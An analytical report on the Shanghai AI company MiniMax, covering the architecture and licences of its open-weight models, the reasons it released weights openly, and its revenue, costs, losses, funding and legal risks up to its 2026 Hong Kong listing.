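# MiniMax's open-weight models and the finances behind them

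## What is MiniMax, and which of its models can anyone download?

MiniMax is an artificial intelligence company in Shanghai. Yan Junjie, formerly of the Chinese computer-vision company SenseTime, founded it around the start of 2022, and its shares have traded in Hong Kong since 9 January 2026. It develops models that produce text, video, speech and music. It earns money through its own apps, such as the companion-chat app Talkie and the video generator Hailuo AI, and by selling other businesses access to its models. The apps came first. For about three years MiniMax kept all its models closed, including "abab", its early family of language models. In January 2025 it began releasing language models that anyone can download, and in July 2026 it did the same with a video model.

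A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, and the code that applies them. Training sets those numbers, at a large cost that comes before the first customer. Inference means running the finished model to answer a request, and it costs money every time. Models read and write text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word, and developers bill by the token. When MiniMax launched its M3 model in 2026, VentureBeat reported a discounted price of $0.30 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written. Those prices were for the API (application programming interface), through which customers' software sends requests to a model on MiniMax's servers.

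Customers can download an open-weight model's parameters and run the model on their own machines, or buy access from a hosting company that has done so. The hosting company owes MiniMax nothing unless the licence requires payment. MiniMax calls its releases "open source", which is a stronger claim. The usual definition, from the Open Source Initiative, doesn't allow a licence to rule out commercial use, and many people also expect the training data to be released. The European Open Source AI Index's *Minimax-M2.5* entry lists downloadable weights for that model but no data sources.

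### Text-01 and the cost of long texts

MiniMax released its first two open-weight models, MiniMax-Text-01 and MiniMax-VL-01, on 15 January 2025. VL-01 is Text-01 with an added component for reading images. The technical paper, *MiniMax-01* (2025), describes a design that differs from nearly every other large language model of its time, chosen because long texts take a lot of computation to process.

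Most language models are transformers, which relate the words of a text to each other through a mechanism called attention. For every token, the model computes three short lists of numbers called the query, key and value. It compares each token's query with the keys of all the tokens before it, converts the resulting scores into weights with a function called softmax, and takes the weighted average of the values. A text of *n* tokens needs roughly *n*²/2 comparisons, so doubling its length quadruples this part of the work.

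Linear attention omits the softmax so that it can multiply matrices in an order that takes less computation for long texts. The queries, keys and values of the whole text form three matrices, Q, K and V, each with *n* rows and *d* columns. Without the softmax, attention amounts to (QKᵀ)V. Computing QKᵀ first produces an *n* by *n* matrix and takes computation proportional to *n*²*d*. Q(KᵀV) gives the same result, but KᵀV is only *d* by *d*, and the total computation is proportional to *nd*². Since *d* is fixed (128 in each of Text-01's attention units), the computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. Standard attention can't use this order because it applies the softmax to QKᵀ before multiplying by V.

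However, a model that writes text cannot use later tokens, so it has to build KᵀV one token at a time, as a running total. Graphics processors (GPUs) are slow at this because they cannot split up the work. Lightning attention, which members of MiniMax's team had published earlier, cuts the text into blocks of *B* tokens. It uses the first order of multiplication inside each block and the second between blocks. The amount of computation is then proportional to *nd*² + *nBd*, which is still linear in *n*.

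The running total stays the same size however long the text becomes, so it loses some detail. In MiniMax's experiments, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, pure lightning attention performed about as well as ordinary attention on most benchmarks but did badly at finding a particular statement hidden in a long document. Ordinary attention can look the statement up because it goes back over the whole text for each new token. MiniMax therefore used both kinds in Text-01, whose 80 layers repeat a pattern of seven lightning attention layers followed by one ordinary attention layer. A 3-billion-parameter model with this pattern scored 98.0 on the retrieval test, while the best comparable model whose more efficient layers covered only a window of recent tokens scored 57.9.

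The square does not vanish from the bill, since one layer in eight still pays it. By the paper's formula, computation per token in an ordinary transformer of width *D* is proportional to 1 + *n*/6*D*, plus small constants; in the hybrid the second term shrinks to *n*/48*D*. Text-01 has a width of 6,144. At that width the length-dependent term in an ordinary transformer would match the rest of the computation at about 37,000 tokens and come to 27 times the rest at a million. In the hybrid it comes to about 3.4 times. (The formula is for a simpler network than Text-01, so these are rough sizes.)

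Text-01 also saves computation by using a mixture of experts. Each layer has 32 sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends every token to two of them. As a result, the model uses only 45.9 billion of its 456 billion parameters for any one token. MiniMax capped the total at 500 billion so that the model, at 8 bits per parameter, could process a million tokens on a single machine with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. This kept MiniMax's own inference cheap, but anyone else who wants to run the model must own or rent a server of that class. On MiniMax's own tests, Text-01 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leading closed models of the day, and it accepted texts 20 to 32 times as long.

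### From M1 to M3

M1 followed in June 2025. It is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, so it benefits directly when long outputs take little computation. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) estimates that the model needs about a quarter as much computation for a 100,000-token answer as DeepSeek's R1, the best-known open-weight reasoning model at the time.

MiniMax taught M1 to reason by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a checker or a second model scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. The same paper reports that this stage alone took 512 Nvidia H800 GPUs three weeks, at a rental cost of $534,700, or about two dollars per GPU-hour. A new algorithm, CISPO, helped. Earlier methods keep training stable by ignoring tokens whose probability has shifted too far in an update. MiniMax found that the ignored tokens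 were often rare words such as "However" and "Wait", which mark turns in a line of reasoning. CISPO keeps every token but caps its influence. On a smaller model from Alibaba, it matched a rival method in half the training steps.

But the $534,700 covers only the reinforcement learning. It leaves out the training of Text-01, the model M1 started from, as well as the further 7.5 trillion tokens of general training that MiniMax added and the fine-tuning on worked examples that followed. It also excludes salaries, data and abandoned experiments. The Text-01 paper mentions a cluster of 1,500 to 2,500 H800s, three to five times the number in the M1 run.

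MiniMax changed direction on 27 October 2025 with M2, a model built for coding and for agents, programs in which a model works through a long task with tools such as a browser or a command line. M2 has 230 billion parameters, of which 10 billion are active per token, less than a quarter as many as in Text-01. In MiniMax's own comparison, M2 scored 69.4 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to real software, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 67.8.

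M2 dropped lightning attention and uses ordinary attention in every layer. Haohai Sun, who led the model's general training, gave two main reasons in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* First, the hybrid had looked as good as ordinary attention on the benchmarks of the Text-01 period, but at larger scale it was clearly weaker at multi-hop reasoning, where an answer depends on linking several facts. That is a serious qualification to the Text-01 paper, whose side-by-side comparisons came from much smaller models. Sun put the commercial point bluntly: "A useless model is useless even if it's free." Second, linear attention was harder to use in practice. In theory it needs less computation than ordinary attention once a text reaches a few thousand tokens, but it is more sensitive to rounding errors. The software that makes inference efficient, for instance by reusing the work already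 done on the earlier part of a conversation, was also mature only for ordinary attention. MiniMax had met the rounding problem before, when a mismatch between its training and inference code stalled M1's reinforcement learning.

M2 needed little computation per token for its size because few of its parameters were active, but on very long texts its attention computation still grew with the square of the text's length. Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, describes ordinary attention as a choice for the M2 series. The series continued with M2.1, M2.5 in February 2026, and M2.7, whose weights were out by April. In mid-2026, M3 tried a third approach, sparse attention, which processes each token using only selected parts of the earlier text. SemiAnalysis lists M3 at about 428 billion parameters. According to MiniMax, M3 needs a twentieth of M2's computation per token at a length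 of a million tokens.

MiniMax released M2's weights and API together, and the API was free for a limited time. But it first sold access to M3 through the API, promising to release the weights within ten days.

### The licences

Whether a company can build on these models depends on the licence that comes with the weights, and MiniMax has changed its terms repeatedly.

| Model | Weights released | Licence | Conditions for a business |
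|---|---|---|---|
| Text-01, VL-01 | January 2025 | MiniMax's own | Permission needed above 100 million monthly users; "Built with MiniMax AI" label; no use to improve other language models |
| M1 | June 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Keep the licence and notices |
| M2 | October 2025 | MIT at launch, later "modified MIT" | Under MIT, keep the notice |
| M2.5 | February 2026 | "Modified MIT", with a separate model licence in the repository | Under the model licence, attribution and a list of banned uses; no size limit |
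| M2.7 | April 2026 | Non-commercial | Written authorisation before any commercial use; "Built with MiniMax M2.7" label |
| M3 | Mid-2026 | MiniMax Community | "Built with MiniMax M3" label; one-time notice; authorisation if the products earn over $20 million a year |
| H3 (video) | July 2026 | MiniMax H3 Community | Separate licence needed in the EU, UK, South Korea and US |

The first licence was stricter than its reputation. Its 100-million-user clause applied only to companies that had already reached that size when the model was released, but its ban on using the model or its output to improve other language models applied to everyone. *Consider making Minimax Text free software, as license is proprietary*, an early complaint on the model's page, cited DeepSeek and Alibaba as better examples. MiniMax released M1 under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows commercial use, modification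 and resale. M2 launched under the equally permissive MIT licence, which VentureBeat welcomed as a win for businesses. MiniMax later changed the label on M2's page from "mit" to "modified-mit" in an edit titled *Update LICENSE*. It gave M2.5 the same label, while the separate model licence (MiniMax, 2026) has no revenue test and allows commercial use.

MiniMax changed its licensing terms with M2.7. The new licence (MiniMax, 2026) requires prior written permission for commercial use, which it defines as any use "primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation", including paid products, commercial APIs and the commercial deployment of fine-tuned versions. A hosting company or start-up could try out M2.7, but would then have to negotiate with MiniMax to use it commercially.

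Ryan Lee, who answers developers for the company, said in a discussion on MiniMax's page for the model that the licence was an attempt to balance open-source values against "business sustainability". A developer in the same thread quoted a company statement saying that hosting companies had been serving MiniMax's models badly, by compressing them too much or silently swapping in something else, and that users then blamed MiniMax. Lee also disclosed "real internal disagreement over whether this project should be open-sourced at all", and warned that a backlash would strengthen the colleagues who had opposed the release.

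The developers' best reply was that MiniMax could protect its brand from bad hosting by enforcing its trademark and letting only hosts that meet a quality standard use the name. It would not need to forbid a small firm from running the model for itself. A ban on all unauthorised commercial use makes more sense as a way to protect API sales. Lee's phrase about sustainability also suggests this motive, though he did not say that hosts were taking MiniMax's customers.

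Others objected that the licence did not match Lee's reassurances. He described personal use as "completely free, no strings attached", yet the list of banned uses, which includes any military purpose, applies to individuals too. The licence text that a developer pasted into the thread has four clauses, while a version in a public licence database has a fifth that expressly permits personal use, including self-hosted coding. MiniMax seems to have added it after the complaints. One developer feared that a hobbyist's bug fix, written with M2.7, could create licensing problems for Linux once companies deployed it. This stretches the wording, which restricts use of the model and works derived from it but does not mention output. A firm whose engineers write its products with M2.7 has more reason to worry, because that use plainly serves commercial advantage.

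Some people were also angry about the words "open source" and the label "modified MIT". Lee conceded that the label was a poor choice and removed it. In a second thread on MiniMax's page, some users defended the company, saying it was odd to complain about a free model worth millions. Another commenter argued on commercial grounds that Google's Gemma 3 had got less attention than its quality deserved because of its licence, and that Google had moved to Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4.

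MiniMax relaxed its licence for M3. A business whose products earn up to $20 million a year needs only to display the label and send one email. A business above that threshold needs MiniMax's consent, and the threshold is roughly where a customer becomes worth negotiating with. Small hosts can therefore compete with MiniMax's API without asking permission. A user in the second M2.7 thread asked Lee to apply the M3 licence to the older model too.

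### H3 and the models that stayed closed

Until July 2026, MiniMax's main open releases were all models that write text. It kept its Hailuo video models, its music generators and speech models such as Speech 02 closed, and sold access to them through its apps and API. Customers who wanted video from a MiniMax model had to buy it from MiniMax or from a firm that paid MiniMax.

H3, released on 31 July 2026, ended that for video, but not everywhere. In *People in the United States of America can't use this model*, Shinku quoted the licence clause that excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the United States. In *Any License Question Ask here!*, MiniMax attributed the American exclusion to its copyright litigation with Hollywood studios and the other three to unsettled rules on AI-generated video. It argued that it can filter requests on its own servers but loses that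 control once the weights are released. It said the restriction meant "not yet", and that people in the four territories could apply for a licence by showing that they had suitable safeguards.

The legal concern is real, but the application process seems minimal. A developer who asked what a hobbyist would have to demonstrate was told that applicants would get access automatically. Another user pointed out that nothing stops people in an excluded country from downloading the model, so the clause mainly restricts companies with something to lose. Those companies can still buy access to H3 through the API, which MiniMax sells worldwide.

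MiniMax left H3-Context-IR, a component of the official workflow that relies on several hosted models, out of the release and offers it through an API instead. Commercial users may also have to pay for a licence. Comfy's *MiniMax commercial licensing* (2026) describes Comfy as the only official reseller of MiniMax's commercial licences for video, audio and music, and tells anyone who runs the models locally for business to buy one. As a reseller, Comfy has an interest in reading the terms broadly. Comfy's cheaper tier covers distilled versions, which are trained to imitate a fuller model at lower running cost; the undistilled weights come with an annual enterprise contract. By September 2026 MiniMax had also released a downloadable music model, Music 3, fine-tuned from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-8B. Companies with total revenue below $20 million a year may use Music 3 commercially for free.

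## Why did MiniMax start to release its models openly?

Yan Junjie has described the years of closed models as a beginner's mistake. KrASIA's *Forget the price wars* (2025) quotes an interview from around the time of the Text-01 release, in which he said that if MiniMax had to start over, "we would have gone open source on day one". In a fuller version of the remark, which the AI newsletter Turing Post printed in a profile after the January 2026 listing, Yan adds that MiniMax was his first company and that he lacked experience.

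### A technology brand, and the case against buying users

Yan's main reason in early 2025 was to build a reputation for technology. He argued that an AI company needs a technology brand because technical progress drives the industry more than anything else. MiniMax's brand came from its products. Its companion apps Talkie and Xingye averaged 14.7 million monthly users in 2024, but nobody outside the company could examine the models behind them.

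He also attacked Chinese AI companies for spending enormous sums to attract users. For two years, he said, they had wrongly believed that more users make a model improve faster. KrASIA estimates that China's ten largest chatbot apps have spent about 1.5 billion yuan ($210 million) on advertising since Moonshot AI, a rival start-up, began to spend heavily. The belief comes from the mobile internet, where every click helps a video app choose what to show next, so the biggest service tends to become the best. Language models learn differently. M1 learned to reason from scored practice problems, and another million people chatting with companion characters would have done little to improve its reasoning.

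These arguments support moving money from advertising to research, but they don't justify releasing open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic built very strong technical reputations on closed models, and a company that agreed with Yan on both points could publish its papers and keep its weights private. He needed a further claim about MiniMax's position in the market, and Turing Post reports one, that companies not clearly in first place have little choice but to open up if they want to stay relevant.

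### Was it because of DeepSeek?

The most obvious possible influence is DeepSeek, the Chinese start-up whose open models became famous worldwide in early 2025. It released DeepSeek-V3 in late December 2024. MiniMax released Text-01, its first open release, on 15 January 2025. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 did not come out until 20 January, so the excitement over R1 cannot explain MiniMax's decision to release Text-01 openly.

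V3 is harder to rule out as a cause. Three weeks is far too short to design and train a model like Text-01, so MiniMax must have had it well under way before V3 appeared. But a company can choose a licence and upload finished weights in a few days. The reception of V3 could have settled an argument inside MiniMax over whether to release the weights, or led the company to bring a planned release forward.

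DeepSeek's influence may also predate V3. In May 2024 it cut the API price of V2, an earlier open-weight model, to as little as one yuan ($0.14) per million tokens, and ByteDance, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent responded by cutting their prices. Yan therefore had months to watch a small Chinese lab win attention with cheap, open models. Meta and Alibaba had also been releasing weights. Turing Post says MiniMax changed its mind gradually over 2024 and 2025, which fits this slower influence better than a sudden reaction to V3.

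R1 probably mattered more for what MiniMax did next. An early complaint about Text-01's licence had cited DeepSeek as a better example, and five months later MiniMax gave M1 a permissive licence and compared its efficiency with R1's. This evidence is circumstantial, but by then any open Chinese reasoning model would be compared with DeepSeek's on licence terms as well as benchmark scores.

### Did Yan's view change?

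The case for openness in the Turing Post profile is more defensive than it was in January 2025. Yan argues that the quality of different companies' models converges quickly, while ecosystems (the developers, tools and habits that grow up around a model) converge slowly. A technical lead is therefore hard to keep, and a company should build an ecosystem while it can. He compares this to mobile phones, where Apple can stay closed because it controls the relationship with the user, while others rely on openness to win adoption, as Android did. The newsletter paraphrases most of this, so the emphasis may be partly its own.

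The comparison with Android fits MiniMax imperfectly. Google could give Android away because Android phones brought people to its search engine and app store, but a hosting company can run M2 without sending MiniMax any customers. Yan's argument for openness also depends on MiniMax's rank, so if the company ever took a clear lead, the same reasoning would give it grounds to close its models again.

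BestHub's *How MiniMax’s Linear‑Attention Architecture Is Redefining Long‑Context AI Models* reports a different motive from Yan, that releasing models openly forces the team to innovate more efficiently. This is the only reason unrelated to market position, and it is plausible, since outsiders will soon find the weaknesses of a model they can run themselves.

In 2026 MiniMax's conduct changed more visibly than Yan's arguments did. The company first offered M2.7 only through its own API and other providers, then released the weights by April under the non-commercial licence. Before that release, ciw.news' *MiniMax closes its weights as China’s open-source era fades* had prematurely called the change a strategic U-turn and seen the same shift at Zhipu, another Chinese lab, which had kept its GLM-5 Turbo model closed. MiniMax again sold access first with M3. When it reported its half-year results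 in August, it described its aim as extending the "performance-cost frontier", according to The Standard's *Chinas MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half*. That meant making models good enough for complex work and then making them cheaper to run, which doesn't require open weights.

### How could free weights earn money?

Yan's technology brand has to produce revenue somehow. The usual explanation is that a good reputation helps a company hire and then attracts developers, who try a free model and end up paying for the API.

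Reputation is the most believable part of the explanation. Anyone with the hardware can run a released model and check the company's claims, and Yan came to think he had underestimated the trust this creates. Releases also attract press coverage. Pandaily's *China’s AI Challenger MiniMax* gave the company better publicity than most advertisements would have when it ranked M1 among the most advanced open-weight models and mistook the reinforcement-learning cost of about $0.53 million for the full cost of training.

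But MiniMax also earned a reputation with models it kept closed. In June 2025 Speech-02 led the speech ranking run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, and Hailuo-02 came second in its video ranking. People who vote in these rankings compare outputs, so they don't need the weights. By 2025 the leading developers were also updating their models at least every three months, so MiniMax has to earn attention again with each release.

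The same reputation should help with hiring. Few people can design and train large models, and many of them like to work where others can see and use the results. A detailed paper might achieve most of this without the weights, though it also gives competitors a list of people to recruit. Openness may also bring in outside help, and Turing Post lists faster feedback and a broader base of contributors among MiniMax's aims. The analogy with open-source software is weak here, because a programmer can fix a fault in Linux and see the fix in the next version, while someone who fine-tunes M2 produces a separate model that MiniMax can't simply merge into M3. The company also kept its training infrastructure private.

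The money would therefore have to come from the API. Free weights compete with it less than one might expect, because most developers can't run the models. At 8 bits per parameter, M2's weights alone take up about 230 gigabytes, which would almost fill three 80-gigabyte GPUs and leave little memory for processing text. A firm that rents such a server pays for it even when it's idle, whereas an API customer pays only for the tokens used. The open weights still protect API customers, who could move to another host or run the model themselves if MiniMax raised its prices or withdrew the model.

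The open releases may have attracted developers, but the evidence is ambiguous. MiniMax counted 90,000 new accounts that used its API in the first nine months of 2025, up from 29,000 in all of 2024, though only about 2,500 accounts spent $50 or more on it in those nine months. The increase coincided with the first open releases, but also with Speech-02 and Hailuo-02, which developers could get only by paying, so it's unclear which of them attracted the new users. Within a week of its launch, M2 was among the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one connection, and it passed 50 billion tokens a day there. But MiniMax was offering the API free at launch, and a free API attracts users whether or not the weights are open.

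**Other companies can sell the same model.** Suppose that serving a million tokens costs *c*, that training the model cost *F*, and that MiniMax sells *Q* million tokens before a newer model replaces it. MiniMax breaks even at a price of *c* + *F*/*Q* per million tokens. A hosting company that downloaded the weights for free has no training cost to recover, so it breaks even at *c*. At 50 billion tokens a day, MiniMax would sell about 18 trillion tokens in a year, and each $10 million of training cost would add about 55 cents to its break-even price per million. For comparison, M3's discounted launch price was 30 cents per million input tokens. MiniMax also sells outside OpenRouter, which spreads the training cost over more tokens and makes the actual increase smaller.

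MiniMax can survive this competition if it serves its own model more cheaply than anyone else, or if customers will pay extra for the original. It can also sell access before it releases the weights, or use the licence to make larger hosts pay. It has tried the last two since M2.7. Both protect revenue by making the models less open, so MiniMax loses some of the goodwill that the releases were supposed to create.

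Besides API access, MiniMax sells licences that let companies run its models on their own systems. This part of the business is less noticed but more exposed to open releases, because the Apache licence that came with M1 let companies run that model themselves without paying. MiniMax could still charge them for its closed models or for help with installation.

**Competitors can learn from the weights.** They can study a released model, fine-tune it, or train their own models on its output, which MiniMax stopped prohibiting with M1. MiniMax has also benefited from other companies' openness, since it used Alibaba's models for both CISPO and Music 3. If Yan is right that model quality converges quickly, MiniMax loses little by releasing its models. But the same premise weakens his argument for a technology brand, because a lead that disappears within months gives customers little reason to stay.

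The best commercial argument for releasing the models openly is that MiniMax gave up little by doing so, because prices had been falling since long before its first release. A consultancy that MiniMax hired for its listing estimates that the industry's average inference cost fell from about $20 per million tokens at the end of 2022 to less than 10 cents two years later. With DeepSeek and Alibaba giving away strong models, MiniMax could hardly have charged much for a closed Text-01. But this argument only explains how MiniMax limited its losses, not how it would pay for the next model. It also applies least to video and speech, where MiniMax had closed models that ranked near the top.

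### What MiniMax told investors

MiniMax used different language in the listing document it published in December 2025. In the summary, it refers to its "proprietary foundation model suite, led by MiniMax-M2", and a page later it calls M1, but not M2, "open-source". The industry chapter does list M2 among China's open-source models. In the *History, Reorganization and Corporate Structure* chapter, MiniMax describes Text-01 as an open-source model with a "proprietary" linear attention mechanism.

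The wording is less contradictory than it seems if "proprietary" means developed in-house, since MiniMax can own the copyright in a model and still let everyone use it. But an investor could easily take the word to mean that competitors don't have the technology. For M2 that would be wrong, because its weights had been public for almost two months.

The summary's view of users seems to differ from Yan's in January 2025. It describes the growing number of app users as a source of "valuable feedback" that allows products to improve rapidly. This claim is about products, while Yan was talking about models, and user feedback can improve an app's menus or characters without improving the underlying model. But Yan himself has not always distinguished between the two. Turing Post also quotes him as saying that consumer apps generate the "diverse, messy, creative data" needed to train general intelligence.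 He may think that a varied group of users helps but that paying for ever more of them does not, which is a much milder view than calling the link a misconception.

The industry chapter describes open and closed models as advancing in parallel. It says open releases push closed developers to work faster and give users models they can customise. But it does not include openness in its account of how companies win. For sales to businesses, it lists performance, cost and stability under heavy use as the main factors, followed by security, compliance and customer support. It lists research ability, commercial ability and organisation as barriers to competition, but not an ecosystem of outside developers, which Yan reportedly considers a more durable advantage than model quality.

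In the risk chapter, MiniMax says it strongly believes in open-source collaboration, but warns that letting others use, modify and redistribute its technology could "limit our ability to commercialize those technologies" or to stand out in the market. It adds that competitors might build rival products on its models, "potentially reducing the demand for our products". Companies list every risk they can think of in such chapters, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the passage is not a forecast, and MiniMax put no figure on the possible loss. But the risk was real, because M2 had launched under the MIT licence in October and any hosting company could already sell it.

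## Where did MiniMax's money come from and go before the listing?

Until it listed, MiniMax was funded mainly by investors. Between the start of 2022 and 30 September 2025, when the accounts in its listing document end, it raised about $1.52 billion by selling preferred shares and took in $87.4 million from customers.

Revenue did grow quickly, from $3.5 million in 2023 to $30.5 million in 2024 and $53.4 million in the first nine months of 2025. That last figure was 2.7 times the total for the same months of 2024, and 73% of it came from outside mainland China. MiniMax breaks the revenue down by product (rounding means the columns don't add up exactly):

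| Revenue, $ million | 2023 | 2024 | Jan–Sep 2025 | Share, Jan–Sep 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie/Xingye | 0.8 | 19.5 | 18.8 | 35% |
| Hailuo AI | – | 2.3 | 17.5 | 33% |
| MiniMax Audio | – | – | 1.1 | 2% |
| MiniMax agent | – | – | 0.8 | 1% |
| Open Platform and other enterprise services | 2.7 | 8.7 | 15.4 | 29% |
| Total | 3.5 | 30.5 | 53.4 | 100% |

The first four rows are MiniMax's own apps, listed in its accounts as "AI-native products". The Open Platform sells access to the models, mainly through the API. Despite its name, it has no special connection with open weights.

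### How each product earns

Talkie, called Xingye in China, brought in $18.8 million in the first nine months of 2025, of which $11.2 million, or about 60%, came from advertising. MiniMax sells the app's ad space to a mediation platform, an intermediary that fills it with advertisements, and earns money when a user views or clicks on one. The other $7.6 million came from subscriptions and in-app purchases by about 1.39 million people, who paid an average of roughly $5 each.

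Advertising also left MiniMax dependent on very few buyers. Its largest customer in 2024 supplied $9.4 million, or 31% of revenue. That was more than the Open Platform line brought in, so the customer was almost certainly an advertising intermediary. The largest customer's share fell to 15% in 2025, mainly because other revenue grew. By then, Talkie's average monthly users had risen 62% from the first nine months of 2024, but its advertising revenue had risen only 13%, so it earned less advertising revenue per user.

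Hailuo AI began charging in October 2024 and carries no advertising. Its users subscribe or buy credits to generate videos, and 311,100 of them spent an average of $56 in the nine months. Hailuo had just over a quarter of Talkie's monthly users but earned almost as much. The app, which is built on closed models, brought in a third of the company's revenue.

The Open Platform bills API customers for the tokens they use. Its reported revenue also includes fees for server capacity that MiniMax reserves for particular companies and for licences to run its models on a customer's own systems. This revenue was 2.6 times as high as in the same months of 2024. Sales outside mainland China rose from $0.1 million to $7.8 million, about four-fifths of the growth. Average spending per paying customer fell from $14,813 to $6,167, which MiniMax attributes to expanding beyond a few large customers. This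 is plausible, since the number of customers spending at least $50 rose from about 400 to 2,500.

### Which business made the gross profit?

Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of serving customers, and gross margin is gross profit as a share of revenue. In the first nine months of 2025, 93% of MiniMax's direct cost was for renting cloud servers to run its models, and most of the rest was commissions to app stores and other distributors. The company's overall gross margin rose from minus 24.7% in 2023 to 12.2% in 2024 and 23.3% in the first nine months of 2025.

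The Open Platform made about 86% of MiniMax's gross profit from 29% of the revenue. It took in $15.4 million and cost $4.7 million to serve, which left $10.7 million, a gross margin of 69.4%. The apps took in $38.0 million, but serving their users cost $36.2 million, which left $1.8 million, a gross margin of 4.7%.

This is probably because most people use the apps for free. The apps averaged 27.6 million monthly users, but fewer than 1.8 million people paid anything during the nine months, and every free conversation or video still uses a server. API customers pay for what they use. Licences may also raise the margin on that business, because companies that run a licensed model on their own systems cost MiniMax almost nothing in inference.

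The Open Platform, the API business that free models are supposed to bring customers to, already had a margin of 75.1% in 2023 and 63.2% in 2024, before MiniMax had released any weights, so these figures don't prove that open weights pay. They also include access to its closed speech and video models, and MiniMax does not report how much each model earned. Among the open models, only Text-01, VL-01 and M1 could have affected the figures, because M2 came out almost four weeks after the accounts closed.

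The growth in foreign sales is better evidence that open weights helped the business than the margin is. Releasing a free model that developers anywhere can test is a cheap way for a little-known Chinese company to find customers abroad. But the closed models Speech-02 and Hailuo-02 could have produced the same growth.

On average, Open Platform customers paid about 3.3 times the direct cost of serving them, a margin of 69.4%. This also left hosting companies plenty of room to undercut MiniMax on models with permissive licences, such as M1. No host could sell a closed model such as Speech-02 without MiniMax's permission, so how safe the margin is depends on how much of it came from closed models.

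### What training cost

Gross margin leaves out the cost of building the models, which MiniMax records under research and development. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax spent $142.4 million on cloud computing for training, more than 11 times its gross profit of $12.5 million. Salaries and other items brought total research and development spending to $180.3 million. The $534,700 for M1's reinforcement learning was less than 0.4% of the spending on cloud computing for training.

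The Open Platform had $15.4 million of revenue in nine months. At its 69.4% margin, it would have needed about $205 million to cover the training bill alone. This comparison is harsh on the platform, because the apps use the same models and ought to share the cost. But at its overall margin of 23.3%, the company would have needed about $610 million of revenue to cover the same bill.

MiniMax's cloud spending on training rose by 38% between the first nine months of 2024 and the same period of 2025. It exceeded gross profit by $129.9 million in the later period, up from $102.6 million. As a share of revenue, the spending fell from 530% to 266.5%. MiniMax highlights this fall and attributes it to more efficient training and scalable infrastructure, but most of it came from revenue growing from a tiny base.

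The cost of training a model doesn't rise with the number of customers, so enough growth could eventually cover that cost if it stayed stable. But MiniMax expects its research spending to keep rising.

### How large was the real loss?

MiniMax reported a loss of $512.0 million for the nine months, almost ten times its revenue. Of this, $313.5 million was a paper loss on preferred shares held by investors from its earlier funding rounds. These investors could convert the shares into ordinary ones or, in certain events, make the company buy them back. Accounting rules treat such shares as debt, measured at their current value. As MiniMax became more valuable, the debt grew, and the company recorded the increase as a loss although it paid nobody. The shares were due to convert automatically into ordinary shares at the listing, which would end this kind of loss.

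MiniMax also reports an adjusted net loss, which was $186.3 million, up from $170.2 million in the same months of 2024. This figure excludes the paper loss, $8.6 million of share-based pay and the costs of the listing (about $3.7 million, by subtraction). It is the better guide to the business, but it makes the business look slightly better than it is because it includes $28.3 million in interest and investment gains on the money MiniMax had raised, more than twice the company's gross profit.

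MiniMax's other large expense was advertising its products. In 2024 it spent $84.9 million on promotion, 2.8 times its revenue. Yan's criticism of companies that buy users came soon after, in January 2025. MiniMax then cut promotion to $36.2 million in the first nine months of 2025, 31% less than in the same months of 2024. Promotion cost about 81 cents per new app account in 2024 and 37 cents in 2025.

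The apps kept growing after the cut, which supports Yan's view that a better product can replace advertising. But the growth came largely from Hailuo, which added 36.6 million accounts, while Talkie added slightly fewer than it had in the same months a year earlier. The cut also didn't immediately reduce cash spending. MiniMax paid $53.5 million for marketing in those nine months, slightly more than in the same period a year earlier, probably because it was still settling bills from 2024.

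### How long would the money last?

On 30 September 2025 MiniMax had $1,046.2 million available, made up of $362.6 million in cash, $644.2 million in short-term investments and $39.4 million in unused bank credit. It assumed it would use $27.9 million a month, counting its operating outflow, equipment and rent. At that rate the money would last about 37 months, until late 2028.

That may be optimistic. MiniMax also said it expected to use an average of $27.9 million a month in 2025, but it had used only about $23.5 million a month up to September. To reach that average, it would have to use roughly $41 million a month in the last quarter. At that rate, the money would last about 25 months.

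MiniMax added to its reserve by listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that it listed under Chapter 18C of the exchange's rules. This chapter admits specialist technology companies that cannot meet the usual financial tests. According to Maples Group (2026), a law firm that advised MiniMax, the offering raised about HK$4.8 billion before costs. That is roughly $617 million, enough for another 22 months at the planned spending rate of $27.9 million a month. Together with the money MiniMax already had, it would last almost five years at that rate, or a little over three years at $41 million a month.

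Investors had agreed in advance to buy more than half of the offering. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut* reports that 14 cornerstone investors had committed about HK$2.7 billion in total. The Star's *Alibaba, Abu Dhabi back AI startup MiniMax’s IPO* (2026) describes investors as undeterred by worries in China about overspending on AI infrastructure without a clear path to profit. MiniMax planned to spend the vast majority of the proceeds over five years on research and development, its largest expense.

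### The legal risks to the apps

The apps supplied 71% of revenue, and both major apps faced legal risks. On 16 September 2025, Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. Discovery and other film companies sued MiniMax in California over Hailuo. They accuse MiniMax of direct infringement, for producing and displaying images and videos of their characters, and of secondary infringement, for knowingly letting users do so and profiting from it.

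The studios listed about 500 registered works and asked for up to $150,000 for each, so MiniMax puts its worst case at $75 million. It denies direct infringement, arguing that Hailuo only produces what users ask for. Against the secondary claims, it argues that Hailuo is a general-purpose tool and that MiniMax gains no direct financial benefit from infringement. It also says that the number of works is much lower than the studios claim, because the same characters recur across many registrations, and that courts rarely award the maximum.

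The argument about the number of works seems reasonable, but the one about financial benefit is harder to accept because Hailuo's users pay to generate videos. MiniMax could afford the $75 million, which is about 7% of the funds it had in September 2025. An injunction that forced it to restrict or withdraw Hailuo could do more lasting damage. MiniMax considers a broad injunction unlikely and expects courts to prefer remedies aimed at particular outputs.

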